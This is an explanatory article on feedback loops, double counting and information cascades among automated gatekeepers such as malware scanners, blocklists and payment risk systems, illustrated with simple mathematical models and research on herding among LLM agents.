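# Feedback loops between automated gatekeepers that read each other's verdicts

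## What it means for automated gatekeepers to read each other

An automated gatekeeper is a computer system whose output determines whether a person, file, website, software agent or payment gets through. Examples include malware scanners, browser blocklists, fraud databases, credit scorers and the filters employers use on job applications. Different organisations build these systems for different purposes, but many of the systems use one another's outputs as evidence. An error in one can therefore spread to others, and it sometimes returns to the system that made it, where it looks like independent confirmation.

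In an invented example, a malware scanner flags a bakery's website on Monday because a harmless script on the order page resembles one that thieves use to copy card numbers. On Tuesday a browser blocklist, which imports all of that scanner's flags, adds the site, and visitors start to see a red warning page. On Wednesday a payment firm's risk software finds the bakery on the blocklist and refuses its card payments. The scanner's scoring formula includes refusals by payment firms, since criminals' sites often attract them, so on Thursday the scanner moves the bakery from "suspicious" to "malicious". When the owner calls the three companies on Friday, they agree with one another and each has a reason to give, but none of their systems has examined the script since Monday.

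Each output in the story is a verdict, meaning a gatekeeper's label, score, rating or listing for one case. The scanner's first verdict was a false positive, meaning a harmless case judged harmful, but it was based on the scanner's own evidence, which is the information a gatekeeper gets by examining the case itself. The blocklist and the payment firm had no evidence of their own about the script. Here, "reading" a system only means using its verdict as an input. The blocklist read the scanner directly, and the payment firm read it indirectly.

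Up to Wednesday, the verdict spreads one way, passing from gatekeeper to gatekeeper without returning to influence its source. The bakery has already lost visitors and card payments as a result. On Thursday the spread becomes a loop, in which a verdict influences other gatekeepers whose verdicts then influence the first. A loop requires a path back to the first gatekeeper, which must also give some weight to what returns. If the scanner had stored the refusal without scoring it, the path would have existed but the score would not have changed. How far the score climbs afterwards depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the signal. Treating a copy of its own finding as a further finding, as the scanner does on Thursday, is called double counting.

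### How a verdict gets from one system to another

The simplest way for one gatekeeper to read another's verdicts is through a data feed. Google maintains Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous websites and files. Google (2017) names Safari and Firefox among the browsers that use it to protect their users, along with apps such as Snapchat that check links before showing them. Google Cloud's *Overview of Web Risk* describes two ways to use a business version. The customer's software can send a web address to Google's server and get back a verdict of safe or unsafe, or it can download a coded copy of the lists, check addresses locally, and contact the server only when something matches. Google warns in the overview that "some safe sites may be classified in error". A customer who receives only the word "unsafe" cannot tell whether the listing has strong or weak grounds. As Google describes the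 service, verdicts pass only from the list to the customer.

An aggregator collects verdicts from many gatekeepers and displays them together. VirusTotal, for example, checks each submitted file or web address with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services. In *How it works*, the company presents itself as a neutral collector ("We simply act as an aggregator of information"), but it also shares the results with the examining partners, "who use results to improve their own systems". One scanner's verdict can therefore affect another's. If scanner A flags a file, the makers of scanner B may adjust their product to match, and A's makers will then see a second detection. VirusTotal's description establishes that this channel exists, but not how much weight any partner gives to the verdicts it receives.

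Verdicts also spread through training data, though more slowly. A machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, and if the labels came from other gatekeepers, it learns their mistakes along with their knowledge. A model that learned from the bakery's false label may flag a florist with the same script, even though no list names the florist and the model consults no list when it decides. This influence is hard to see from outside, and the makers of the original system may not know about it either. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that silently take another model's output as input, often from files or logs that someone left accessible. The paper attributes this to engineers under deadline using the most convenient signal. It also points out that correcting a faulty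 input may suddenly worsen the performance of a model that has adapted to it, which makes errors harder to fix at their source.

The last route needs no data connection. Suppose the payment firm's refusal cuts the bakery's income, and a credit scorer lowers the bakery's rating because of the fall. The scorer never received the scanner's flag. It measured the bakery's accounts correctly, so by definition this is own evidence, even though the scanner's mistake caused the fall in income. Sculley and colleagues describe "hidden feedback loops" in which two systems influence each other "indirectly through the world", even when they belong to unconnected companies. In their hypothetical example, two investment firms each use a stock-market prediction model, and a bug in one model changes what the other buys. They report no measured case. An audit that lists every data feed between two gatekeepers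 will miss this route.

### Why firms read one another's verdicts

Automated gatekeepers rely on each other's verdicts largely because they have to act quickly. Safe Browsing finds thousands of unsafe sites every day, and according to Google (2024), most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes. Chrome used to check addresses against a list on the user's device that refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes, so many sites disappeared before the list included them. Google responded by having Chrome check a central list in real time. A browser maker or payment firm that examined every site itself would have just as little time and fewer resources. The need for speed also leaves little time for a person to review a new listing before other systems act on it.

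Firms also save money by dividing the work. A payment firm knows about payments but may have no malware laboratory, while an antivirus company has the laboratory but may know little about payments. Pooling verdicts also reduces the cost of connecting services. If 70 services exchanged verdicts directly, they would need 2,415 links, but through an aggregator they need only 70.

Researchers have measured the harm from refusing to share in one field, the removal of phishing sites. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove these fake pages, which collect customers' passwords. In 2008 Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, who were receiving lists of phishing sites from several of these companies, noticed that the companies were not passing the lists to each other. A site that one company had found would stay up because another company held the bank's contract and didn't know about the site. *Non-cooperation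 in the fight against phishing*, a post about their paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer on average when it learned late. Using what they called a "rough and ready" model and lists from just two companies, Moore and Clayton estimated that the delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

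A vice president of Cyveillance, a firm in that business, objected in the comments that compulsory sharing would force the strongest companies to give expensive data to weaker rivals, and that the strongest would then leave the market. The objection is serious, and Moore and Clayton's later proposal partly answers it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* suggests a members' club in which companies that take more data than they give pay those that give more than they take. A trusted third party would mark every submission with its source and the time. The marks are meant for settling accounts, but they would also help members see whether two reports of a site were separate discoveries or one was a copy of the other.

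The information that take-down companies failed to share, though, was mostly leads, which the recipient can check. A company that receives the address of a live phishing site can open the page. Antivirus firms, which Moore and Clayton held up as the better model, had exchanged samples of suspect code since the early 1990s, and the recipient can judge a sample for itself too. So the 2008 figures strongly support sharing evidence, but give weaker support for adopting another firm's conclusions. Firms adopt them anyway to save the time and staff that checking requires.

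Reading other gatekeepers' verdicts can make a list more accurate. During the pandemic, a volunteer group called the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition published a blocklist and used VirusTotal to check its members' submissions automatically. *Helping hands* (2022), a study of the coalition, found that the list had a low rate of false positives but had drifted from its purpose, with only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains related to COVID-19. Existing abuse-detection systems already had 58.4% of the listed domains on record when they were listed, compared with 25.1% of the COVID-related ones. Such a check lets through what other gatekeepers have already found and holds back what is new, but the coalition existed to find new threats. The influence ran one way, from the scanners to the list, and made the list less useful without spreading any error.

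### Three causes of agreement

Several gatekeepers may give the same verdict because they read each other, because they share a model, or because they each found the same true facts. Suppose five scanners flag the bakery. If four of them imported the fifth's verdict, only one scanner examined the script. If all five examined it with the same licensed detection model, their results were bound to match. But if the script really does steal card numbers, five different scanners may each have detected the theft, and their agreement would then reflect five separate findings.

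These causes of agreement look identical to the bakery, but they call for different responses. Cutting the feeds between the scanners stops the copying, but scanners that share a model can still make the same errors. Replacing some of the models helps with those errors but doesn't stop the copying. If the scanners agree because the facts support their verdict, any repair makes matters worse. Real cases can also mix the causes, since two scanners may share a model for one kind of file and import verdicts for another.

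AI has made the sharing of models more of a concern. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, because few developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. The agents would then share failures, biases and security holes. This condition, called monoculture, doesn't require the agents to communicate. A later section covers attempts to measure it. The report also notes that automated trading programs with similar strategies may all sell at once because they respond to the same signal. An observer who saw only the sales could easily think the programs were following each other.

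Writers on AI do not always distinguish reading from monoculture. In *The Invisible Handshake*, a 2026 opinion article from United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that people who pass one language model's answer to a second model for checking get an "illusion of independent validation", because the second model builds on the text it receives and because both models rely on similar data. The first reason describes reading, and the second is closer to monoculture. A user could avoid the reading by asking the second model the same question without showing it the first answer, but the two models would still rely on similar data.

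### What the research on feedback loops covers

There is a substantial literature on feedback in automated decisions, most of it about a single system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow their terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In an open-loop system, outputs only move forward, even if they pass through several components in a row. In a closed-loop system, an output comes back as an input to an earlier component. A one-way spread between gatekeepers is open-loop in this sense. The classification sorts loops by the part of the decision process that the decision comes back to change:

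| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | People whose accent a voice assistant handles badly stop using it |
| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises |
| Model | The data for retraining | A hiring algorithm learns only about candidates whom the firm hired |
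| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

These five types covered the examples in the 24 papers used to check them. In each type, the decision feeds back into the process that made it, and none includes a second gatekeeper that issues its own verdict. The credit example comes closest, because a credit score is itself a verdict, usually produced by a separate company. A lender that reads the score and then changes it by lending is therefore in a loop with another gatekeeper. But the classification treats the score as a property of the borrower and leaves out the scoring company.

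Pagan and colleagues also show that loops can help as well as harm. In one of their simulations of an online platform, a sampling loop shrank one group of users from 504 to 89 out of 1,000. In another, the system initially underestimated one group's interests, and a feature loop removed the error because each round added accurate new observations. The bakery's loop, by contrast, added no new observation of the script.

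In the multi-agent report, Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation", although they will interact once in use. They knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. They argue that a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network. The bakery's gatekeepers would do well in tests of individual systems. The blocklist imports flags correctly, the payment firm correctly refuses listed merchants, and payment refusals may well predict malware in the scanner's historical data. Only a test that joined the three would reveal the feedback loop. The report recommends such joint tests, along with simulations and the monitoring of whole networks.

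The paper's own experiment on the spread of errors used a chain with no return path. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, each time from the previous version, and the researchers tested whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This result is limited because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the instructions asked for changes of style, such as a humorous tone, that would lose some facts no matter who did the rewriting. It is evidence that errors build up in a one-way chain, but the experiment did not test loops.

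Joint testing is also difficult in practice because the tester has to know which systems to test together. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, observe that there is no comprehensive register of deployed algorithms, and that even the firms deploying them may be unable to find out what other systems are operating around them. They propose registration and licensing, partly because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems, so halving the systems cuts the interactions to about a quarter.

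## When a loop fades and when it grows

In the bakery example, the scanner's own flag came back to it on Thursday as a payment refusal, which raised the site's score. The higher score can then pass through the blocklist and the payment firm again. The loop gain determines whether the score settles or keeps climbing. Three small models show how, though all are much simpler than any working system.

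### Two scores that feed each other

Suppose that gatekeepers A and B each give a website a risk score, and that only A has examined the site. Let a be A's score and b be B's. Let e be the score that A's own evidence supports, and let w be the weight that each gatekeeper gives to the other's score. Then:

a = e + w·b

b = w·a

A signal that leaves A comes back multiplied by w twice, so the loop gain is w². Replacing b in the first equation with w·a gives a = e + w²·a, which rearranges to:

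a = e / (1 − w²)

If w is 0.5, the loop gain is 0.25. The first trip adds 0.25e to A's score, the next adds 0.0625e, and the score settles at 1.33e. If w is 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and the score settles at 5.26e. The loop is still stable because the signal fades on every trip, but the score ends up more than five times as high as the evidence supports.

At w = 1 the whole signal returns on each trip, and the score grows from e to 2e to 3e without end. The equation becomes a = e + a, which has no solution unless e is zero. Above 1, each trip adds more than the one before. At w = 1.1 the score runs e, 2.21e, 3.67e, 5.45e. The formula still gives a value, −4.76e, but a score that starts at e moves further from it on every trip and never settles. Two pricing programs on Amazon once drove up a book's price through a loop with a gain above 1 (discussed in the section on markets).

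The gain is the product of the two weights, which need not be equal. If A gives B's score a weight of 2 and B gives A's score a weight of 0.4, the loop still fades because the gain is 0.8. Either gatekeeper can therefore stop the growth by lowering only its own weight, but it can't calculate the gain without the other's weight.

The gain also determines how quickly a correction takes effect. Suppose A's evidence turns out to be wrong and A sets e to zero. The score is then multiplied by w² on each trip, so removing more than 90% of it takes two trips at w = 0.5 and eleven at w = 0.9.

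### Larger groups

With many gatekeepers, the same model becomes s = e + W·s, where s lists their scores, e lists the score that each one's own evidence supports, and W is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight gatekeeper i gives to gatekeeper j. The scores settle if the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Roughly, the spectral radius is the factor by which one round of reading multiplies the most persistent pattern of scores. For A and B it equals w, and the loop gain is w² because a round trip takes two readings.

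In a chain with no return path, the spectral radius is exactly 0, however large the weights are. A large error can still travel far along the chain, but it stops growing at the end.

The size of the group matters as much as the weights do. Suppose every gatekeeper gives every other a weight of 0.3, and only A has any evidence:

| Gatekeepers | Spectral radius | A's final score | Final score of each of the others |
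|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.10e | 0.33e |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.35e | 0.58e |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.08e | 2.31e |
| 5 | 1.2 | none | none |

An auditor who examined any two members of the group of five would find a gain of 0.09 between them and no cause for concern. The group is unstable because a signal can return by many routes.

### Listings that hold each other up

Many verdicts are binary, such as whether a site is on a list. Suppose two gatekeepers, A and B, each list a site if they have their own evidence that day or if the other listed it the day before. On day 1, A lists a site on mistaken evidence, which its staff withdraw on day 3.

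| Day | A's own evidence | A lists the site | B lists the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

From day 3 neither gatekeeper has any evidence, but both listings remain, even though each gatekeeper follows its rule correctly. A full listing at A produces a full listing at B, which produces one at A, so neither fades. If neither gatekeeper had ever listed the site, the same rules would have kept it clear, so the difference comes only from the site's history. The section on lock-in covers real listings that persist.

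Removing the site from one list may not help. Suppose A's staff delete the listing by hand on day 5. On day 6, A lists the site again because B listed it on day 5, while B drops it because A did not. On day 7 they swap, and the listing passes back and forth indefinitely. If the systems refresh at irregular times, the site ends up on both lists if A refreshes first after the deletion, and on neither if B does. The deletion is certain to last only if both gatekeepers delete their listings together or one of them stops counting the other's listing.

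A stricter rule makes such a loop harder to start but no easier to end. Suppose each of three gatekeepers lists an item only if it has its own evidence or both of the others list the item. A single false positive doesn't spread. But if two gatekeepers wrongly list the same item at the same time, the third lists it too, and each listing then meets the rule because of the other two.

### Counting one finding several times

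In the third model, 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, so the odds are 1 to 999 before any scan. A scanner's flag multiplies those odds by 10, as it would if the scanner flagged half of all malicious files and 5% of harmless ones. Five independent flags multiply the odds by 100,000, which raises the probability that the file is malicious to about 99%. If the last four flags are copies of the first, the odds stay at 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

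| Independent findings among the five flags | Probability that the file is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

A gatekeeper that treats all five flags as independent calculates 99% in every row. In the top row, about 99 of every 100 files with those flags are harmless.

This mistake could happen without a loop, for example if four scanners copied a fifth, but a loop repeats it. In *State Estimation*, Li (2026) works through a case in which two estimators start with the same estimate from a single source. They take turns sending each other their estimates, and the recipient combines the two as if they were independent. The estimate never changes, but its variance, the measure of its uncertainty, falls to 1/2 of the original, then to 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, and approaches zero. Each denominator is the sum of the two before it, because the recipient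 adds the sender's confidence to its own. Li compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society.

False confidence also weakens later corrections. Estimators of this kind weight each input by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A new, independent measurement as accurate as the original should make up half of the combined estimate, but after the five exchanges in Li's example, it would make up one fourteenth.

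### Data incest and its remedies

Engineers who combine estimates from several sensors or robots call this problem data incest. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, illustrate it with a restaurant. A diner rates the restaurant as excellent on a review site. A second diner, influenced by the rating, goes there and also rates it well. The first diner sees the new rating, takes it as confirmation and enters another good one, so she counts her own evidence twice. Data incest differs from a cascade, the subject of the next section, because each diner still uses her own evidence.

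To analyse such cases, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles draw each person at each moment as a separate point, with arrows showing how information passed between the points. The first diner is one point before the second rating and another after it. Her first impression reaches the later point by two paths, one through her own memory and one through the other diner.

They also looked for this pattern in an experiment with 36 students, who worked in pairs over 1,658 trials. Each pair had to judge which of two grids of circles had the larger average diameter, and each student saw the partner's last answer before responding again. In 79% of trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner and then returned through the partner's answer. In 21%, the pattern occurred and at least one student changed an answer. The experiment does not show how often double counting caused the change, because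 nobody recorded what the students privately saw. The pattern was also likely to be common because the two students took turns seeing each other's answers. The figures show how easily the conditions for double counting arise among people, whose habits may differ from those of automated gatekeepers.

Language models can meet the same conditions. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes agents that update a shared estimate whenever new text arrives, in no fixed order. One agent adds an observation, other agents build on the result, and the first agent then adds its old observation to an estimate that already includes it. The paper explains how this could happen but does not measure it, and it leaves remedies to future work.

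One remedy is to track where each message came from. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that a system with the full diagram of the paths messages take can remove the double counting exactly. It calculates a weight for every earlier message from the paths alone, then adds the weighted messages on a logarithmic scale. For example, if blocklists B and C both copy a finding from scanner A and add findings of their own, a gatekeeper D that reads both lists gives B and C weights of +1 and A a weight of −1, which subtracts the extra copy of A's finding.

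D can only do this if it also receives A's finding directly. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles show that if each participant combines only what its immediate contacts send, exact removal is impossible whenever the calculation needs a message from someone further away. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) attributes data incest partly to random communication delays. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call keeping track of shared information "a cumbersome, or even impossible, task".

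The alternative is to combine estimates so cautiously that hidden copying can do no harm. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors "fails routinely" in groups of machines. A standard method for such cases is covariance intersection, which averages the precision of two estimates instead of adding it:

1/v = k/v₁ + (1 − k)/v₂

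Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two estimates, v is the variance of the result, and k is a number between 0 and 1. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the result is as uncertain as either of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the method avoids overconfidence whatever the relationship between the estimates.

This protection gives too little weight to independent evidence. Li calls the method pessimistic because it treats all inputs as fully dependent. The same idea would give each of the five flags a weight of one fifth, so together they would multiply the odds by 10. A file that five scanners had independently caught would still come out at 1%, and a gatekeeper using this rule would let it through.

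Li also describes a compromise, the split covariance intersection filter. It splits each estimate into a part known to be independent and a part that may overlap with other estimates, and only the second part gets the cautious treatment. Gatekeepers could do something similar by each publishing one score based on their own evidence and another that includes the verdicts they have read. Readers could then add up the first scores, although those from scanners that share a model would still need the cautious treatment.

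### A model that learns from its own effects

Verdicts can also return through training data, a slower route that the models above do not include. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies a single model that retrains repeatedly on data its own predictions have altered. For example, when buyers follow a model's house price forecasts, their purchases enter its next training set.

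Their main theorem concerns the distribution of the model's errors, the gaps between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. When the model predicts a single number, let f_t(x) be the probability density of an error of size x in round t. The theorem assumes that in every round

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t · |g(ψ_t · x)|

where g is a fixed function with a finite area under it and ψ_t is a scaling factor for that round. The right-hand side is an envelope that contains the error distribution. As ψ_t rises, the envelope becomes taller and narrower, and as ψ_t falls, it becomes lower and wider. Veprikov and colleagues prove that if ψ_t grows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero, and that if ψ_t shrinks to zero, they spread out without limit.

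The model's measured error can shrink to zero without its forecasts getting better, because the model influences the outcomes in the data. If buyers paid exactly what the model forecast, its error would be zero even if the forecasts were far from what the houses would otherwise have sold for. Veprikov and colleagues call this case a positive feedback loop. Similarly, a scanner would seem to improve if its makers judged it by its agreement with gatekeepers that copy it.

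Another theorem is close to the idea of loop gain. If the error distribution keeps its shape and the system's rules never change, then ψ_t = cᵗ for some constant c, so each round divides the width of the errors by c. An observer could then estimate c from a short run and predict the long-term result.

The team tested the theory with simple regression models and artificial data. They varied the share of outcomes that the model's predictions replaced, and how closely the replacements matched the predictions. When predictions replaced all outcomes, the errors shrank towards zero if the replacements were exact and spread if they had a lot of added noise. When predictions replaced only a tenth of the outcomes, the errors hardly changed. In some runs with fixed rules, the results followed one value of c and then another. The team suspects that the change came when predictions had replaced all of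 the original data.

The theorem establishes what follows from a narrowing or widening envelope, but not which real systems have one, and Veprikov and colleagues leave the construction of g to future work. Their experiments include only one learning system, whose users follow its predictions to the same degree throughout. The results support the view that a model can corrupt its own data, but provide little evidence about how several gatekeepers would affect one another.

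### How real gatekeepers depart from the models

Real verdicts reach the other gatekeeper after a delay. In the linear model, the delay changes how long the scores take to settle but not whether they settle. The loop with w = 0.9 needed eleven trips to lose 90% of a withdrawn score. That takes eleven hours if each trip takes an hour, but almost a year if one gatekeeper updates only once a month.

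Most scores also have a maximum, which prevents endless growth but can make an error permanent. If both scores in the loop with w = 1.1 are capped at 10e, A's score reaches the cap on the fifth trip. If A then withdraws its evidence, B's capped score still contributes 1.1 × 10e, which is enough to keep A's at the maximum. Each score now sustains the other, as the listings did.

In the models, each gatekeeper's own evidence is fixed, but in practice verdicts can change it, as the payment firm's refusal did when it cut the bakery's income. Such effects can raise the gain, or lower it if a rising score prompts a person to inspect and clear the site.

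Firms also change their rules, and a loop can grow even if each set of rules alone would make it fade. Suppose that on odd days A gives B's score a weight of 2 and B gives A's a weight of 0.1, and that on even days they swap these weights. The loop gain is 0.2 under either set of rules. But a score of 1 at B becomes 2 at A on the first day and 4 at B on the second, and it keeps quadrupling every two days. Such regular alternation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that testing each version separately cannot guarantee that the sequence of versions is safe.

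## Cascades: following earlier verdicts instead of one's own evidence

In the loops described so far, gatekeepers still used their own evidence, even when they gave too much weight to the verdicts they read. Gatekeepers can also enter a cascade, a run of decisions in which each one follows the earlier verdicts regardless of its own evidence. Economists first worked out the theory for people. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that cascades can arise even among deciders who reason perfectly and have no wish to conform. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of "herd behavior" that same year.

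One of their examples concerns gatekeeping. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it, because no referee judges quality perfectly. If the second journal also rejects the paper, a referee at a third has even more reason to doubt it. Only rejections can accumulate this way, because an acceptance ends the search for a journal.

### Why the third decider ignores its own test

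Suppose a website is equally likely to be malicious or harmless. Gatekeepers A, B, C and so on examine it in turn, and each lists it as malicious or clears it. Each runs its own test, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each can read the earlier verdicts, in order, but not the test results behind them. A gatekeeper that calculates that both possibilities are equally likely flips a coin.

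The site is harmless, but A's test wrongly indicates that it is malicious. A has no other evidence, so it lists the site. B can infer A's test result from the listing. If B's test also indicates "malicious", B lists the site. If B's test indicates "harmless", the two results cancel out and B flips a coin. Suppose B lists the site too.

C now has two listings in front of it and a test result of its own that indicates "harmless". To weigh them, it needs the probability of two listings in each case. If the site is malicious, A lists it with probability 2/3. B then lists it with probability 5/6, which is 2/3 for a correct test plus half of the remaining 1/3 for the coin. If the site is harmless, the corresponding figures are 1/3 and 2/3:

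two listings, if the site is malicious: 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9

two listings, if the site is harmless: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

The two listings therefore make the odds 5 to 2 that the site is malicious. C's own test result, "harmless", is twice as likely for a harmless site as for a malicious one, so it halves those odds to 5 to 4. The probability that the site is malicious is still 56%, so C lists it despite its own test result.

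C would have listed the site even if its test had indicated "malicious", so its verdict gives no information about its test result. D can infer this, and it has the same two informative verdicts as C and a test of the same quality. It therefore lists the site whatever its test shows, and so does every gatekeeper after it.

### The chance of a wrong cascade

If each test is right with probability p, a harmless site can meet three outcomes at A and B:

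| Verdicts of A and B | Probability | Value when p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear the site | p(1 + p)/2 | 5/9 |
| One clears it, one lists it | p(1 − p) | 2/9 |
| Both list it | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 2/9 |

Two matching verdicts start a cascade. Two opposite verdicts cancel out, which puts C and D in the position that A and B started from. The probability x of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore the probability that it starts at once, plus the probability of a split followed by another chance to go wrong:

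x = 2/9 + (2/9)·x

This gives x = 2/7, or about 29%. Splits rarely last, and the probability that no cascade has started after ten gatekeepers is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,850.

One gatekeeper working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so reading each other's verdicts barely helps the group. The result is very different if the gatekeepers share their test results, so that the last one can follow the majority of all the tests:

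| Number of gatekeepers | Last verdict wrong if each knows only earlier verdicts | Last verdict wrong if all share test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 28.8% | 21.0% |
| 11 | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| 25 | 28.6% | 4.2% |

When gatekeepers share their test results, a wrong start does not last, because each one adds its result to the common pool even if its verdict contradicts that result. The pool stops growing as soon as a cascade begins if they share only verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues call this a "complete blockage of learning" in a later review of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

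More accurate tests make wrong cascades less likely but don't eliminate them. If each test is right 80% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is 14%, and at 90% it is 6%. If A's test is even slightly more accurate than the others, B should follow A whenever their results conflict, and the whole group then copies the result of a single test. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the later deciders would be better off if A's test were slightly less accurate than theirs, because B would then use its own. For gatekeepers that read each other's verdicts, this means that the group learns least when the most respected scanner publishes first.

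The model depends on coarse verdicts. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action if deciders can choose from a continuous range of actions. A gatekeeper that publishes a precise score based on its own evidence reveals much more to its readers than one that publishes only "listed" or "clear".

### Why cascades break easily

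A cascade of a thousand listings may rest on only two tests, or on one test and a coin toss. Suppose a public report then describes the site as harmless, and such reports are right 60% of the time, less often than any gatekeeper's test. The report lowers the odds that the site is malicious from 5 to 2 to 5 to 3. If the next gatekeeper's own test also indicates "harmless", the odds fall to 5 to 6, and it clears the site. Its verdict again depends on its own evidence, so the cascade is over, regardless of how many listings came before.

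Repeated releases of public evidence can therefore make a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 deciders whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the group ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal, no more accurate than a private one, raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

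A cascade is this fragile only if the deciders account for most of the verdicts being copies. A gatekeeper that treats ten listings as ten independent tests calculates odds of 1,024 to 1, and the public report lowers them only to 683 to 1.

In the model, each gatekeeper decides only once, so influence passes only from earlier verdicts to later ones. The cascade becomes a feedback loop if the gatekeepers revise their verdicts, or if they all read and update a shared tally.

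### From people to language models

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how a shared tally affects people in Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the participants among separate "worlds". In eight of these, participants could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song, while those in an independent world saw no counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly arranged grid and then with the most downloaded songs at the top of a list. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict from one world to the next, especially when the songs were ranked by downloads.

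In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted the experiment for large language models (LLMs) in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They tested 13 models, from small open ones such as Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To avoid songs the models might know from training data, they generated 48 new ones with the music program Suno. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

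For each model, the team created one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts, and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In the eight "weak influence" worlds, agents saw the titles in random order with counts beside them. In the eight "strong influence" worlds, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended titles came first. The 13 models had 168,480 agents in total.

Each agent acted only once, so none was influenced by its own earlier recommendation or revised its verdict. The shared count influenced recommendations, which in turn changed the count. The experiment is therefore evidence about a true feedback loop, but one between the population and the count.

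### How far the models departed from independent judgment

The team used two main measures, both based on market share, meaning the fraction of all recommendations in a world that went to a given song. The first measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares an influence world with the independent world:

D = Σ p(i) · log[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum covers all 48 songs. The team added half a recommendation to every song's count so that no share was zero. Identical shares give a divergence of 0. If there were only two songs, with shares of 50% each in the independent world and 90% and 10% in the influence world, the divergence would be about 0.37 using natural logarithms.

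The second measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with each other. For each song, the team averaged the absolute difference in market share across all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, then averaged the results over the songs. A high value means that the same model and the same songs produced different hits in different worlds.

All 13 models diverged from their independent judgments at both levels of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as the Music Lab participants under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The models differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's divergence was more than eight times that figure.

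Unpredictability also rose. For the eight models that do not reason step by step before they answer, a song's share under strong influence differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds, compared with 0.3 points without counts. The 2.9-point difference is larger than the 2.1% share each song would have if all were equally popular. These eight models were more than twice as unpredictable as people at both levels of influence. The five reasoning models were slightly above the human average, though GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it under strong influence.

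Hashemi and colleagues also tested how well the first 30 agents in each world predicted what the remaining 690 would recommend. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Population | Influence | Later choices and the first 30 | All choices and the independent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| People | Strong | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.88 | 0.74 |
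| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The first 30 agents were a better predictor than the independent world in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents and 0.118 with the independent world.

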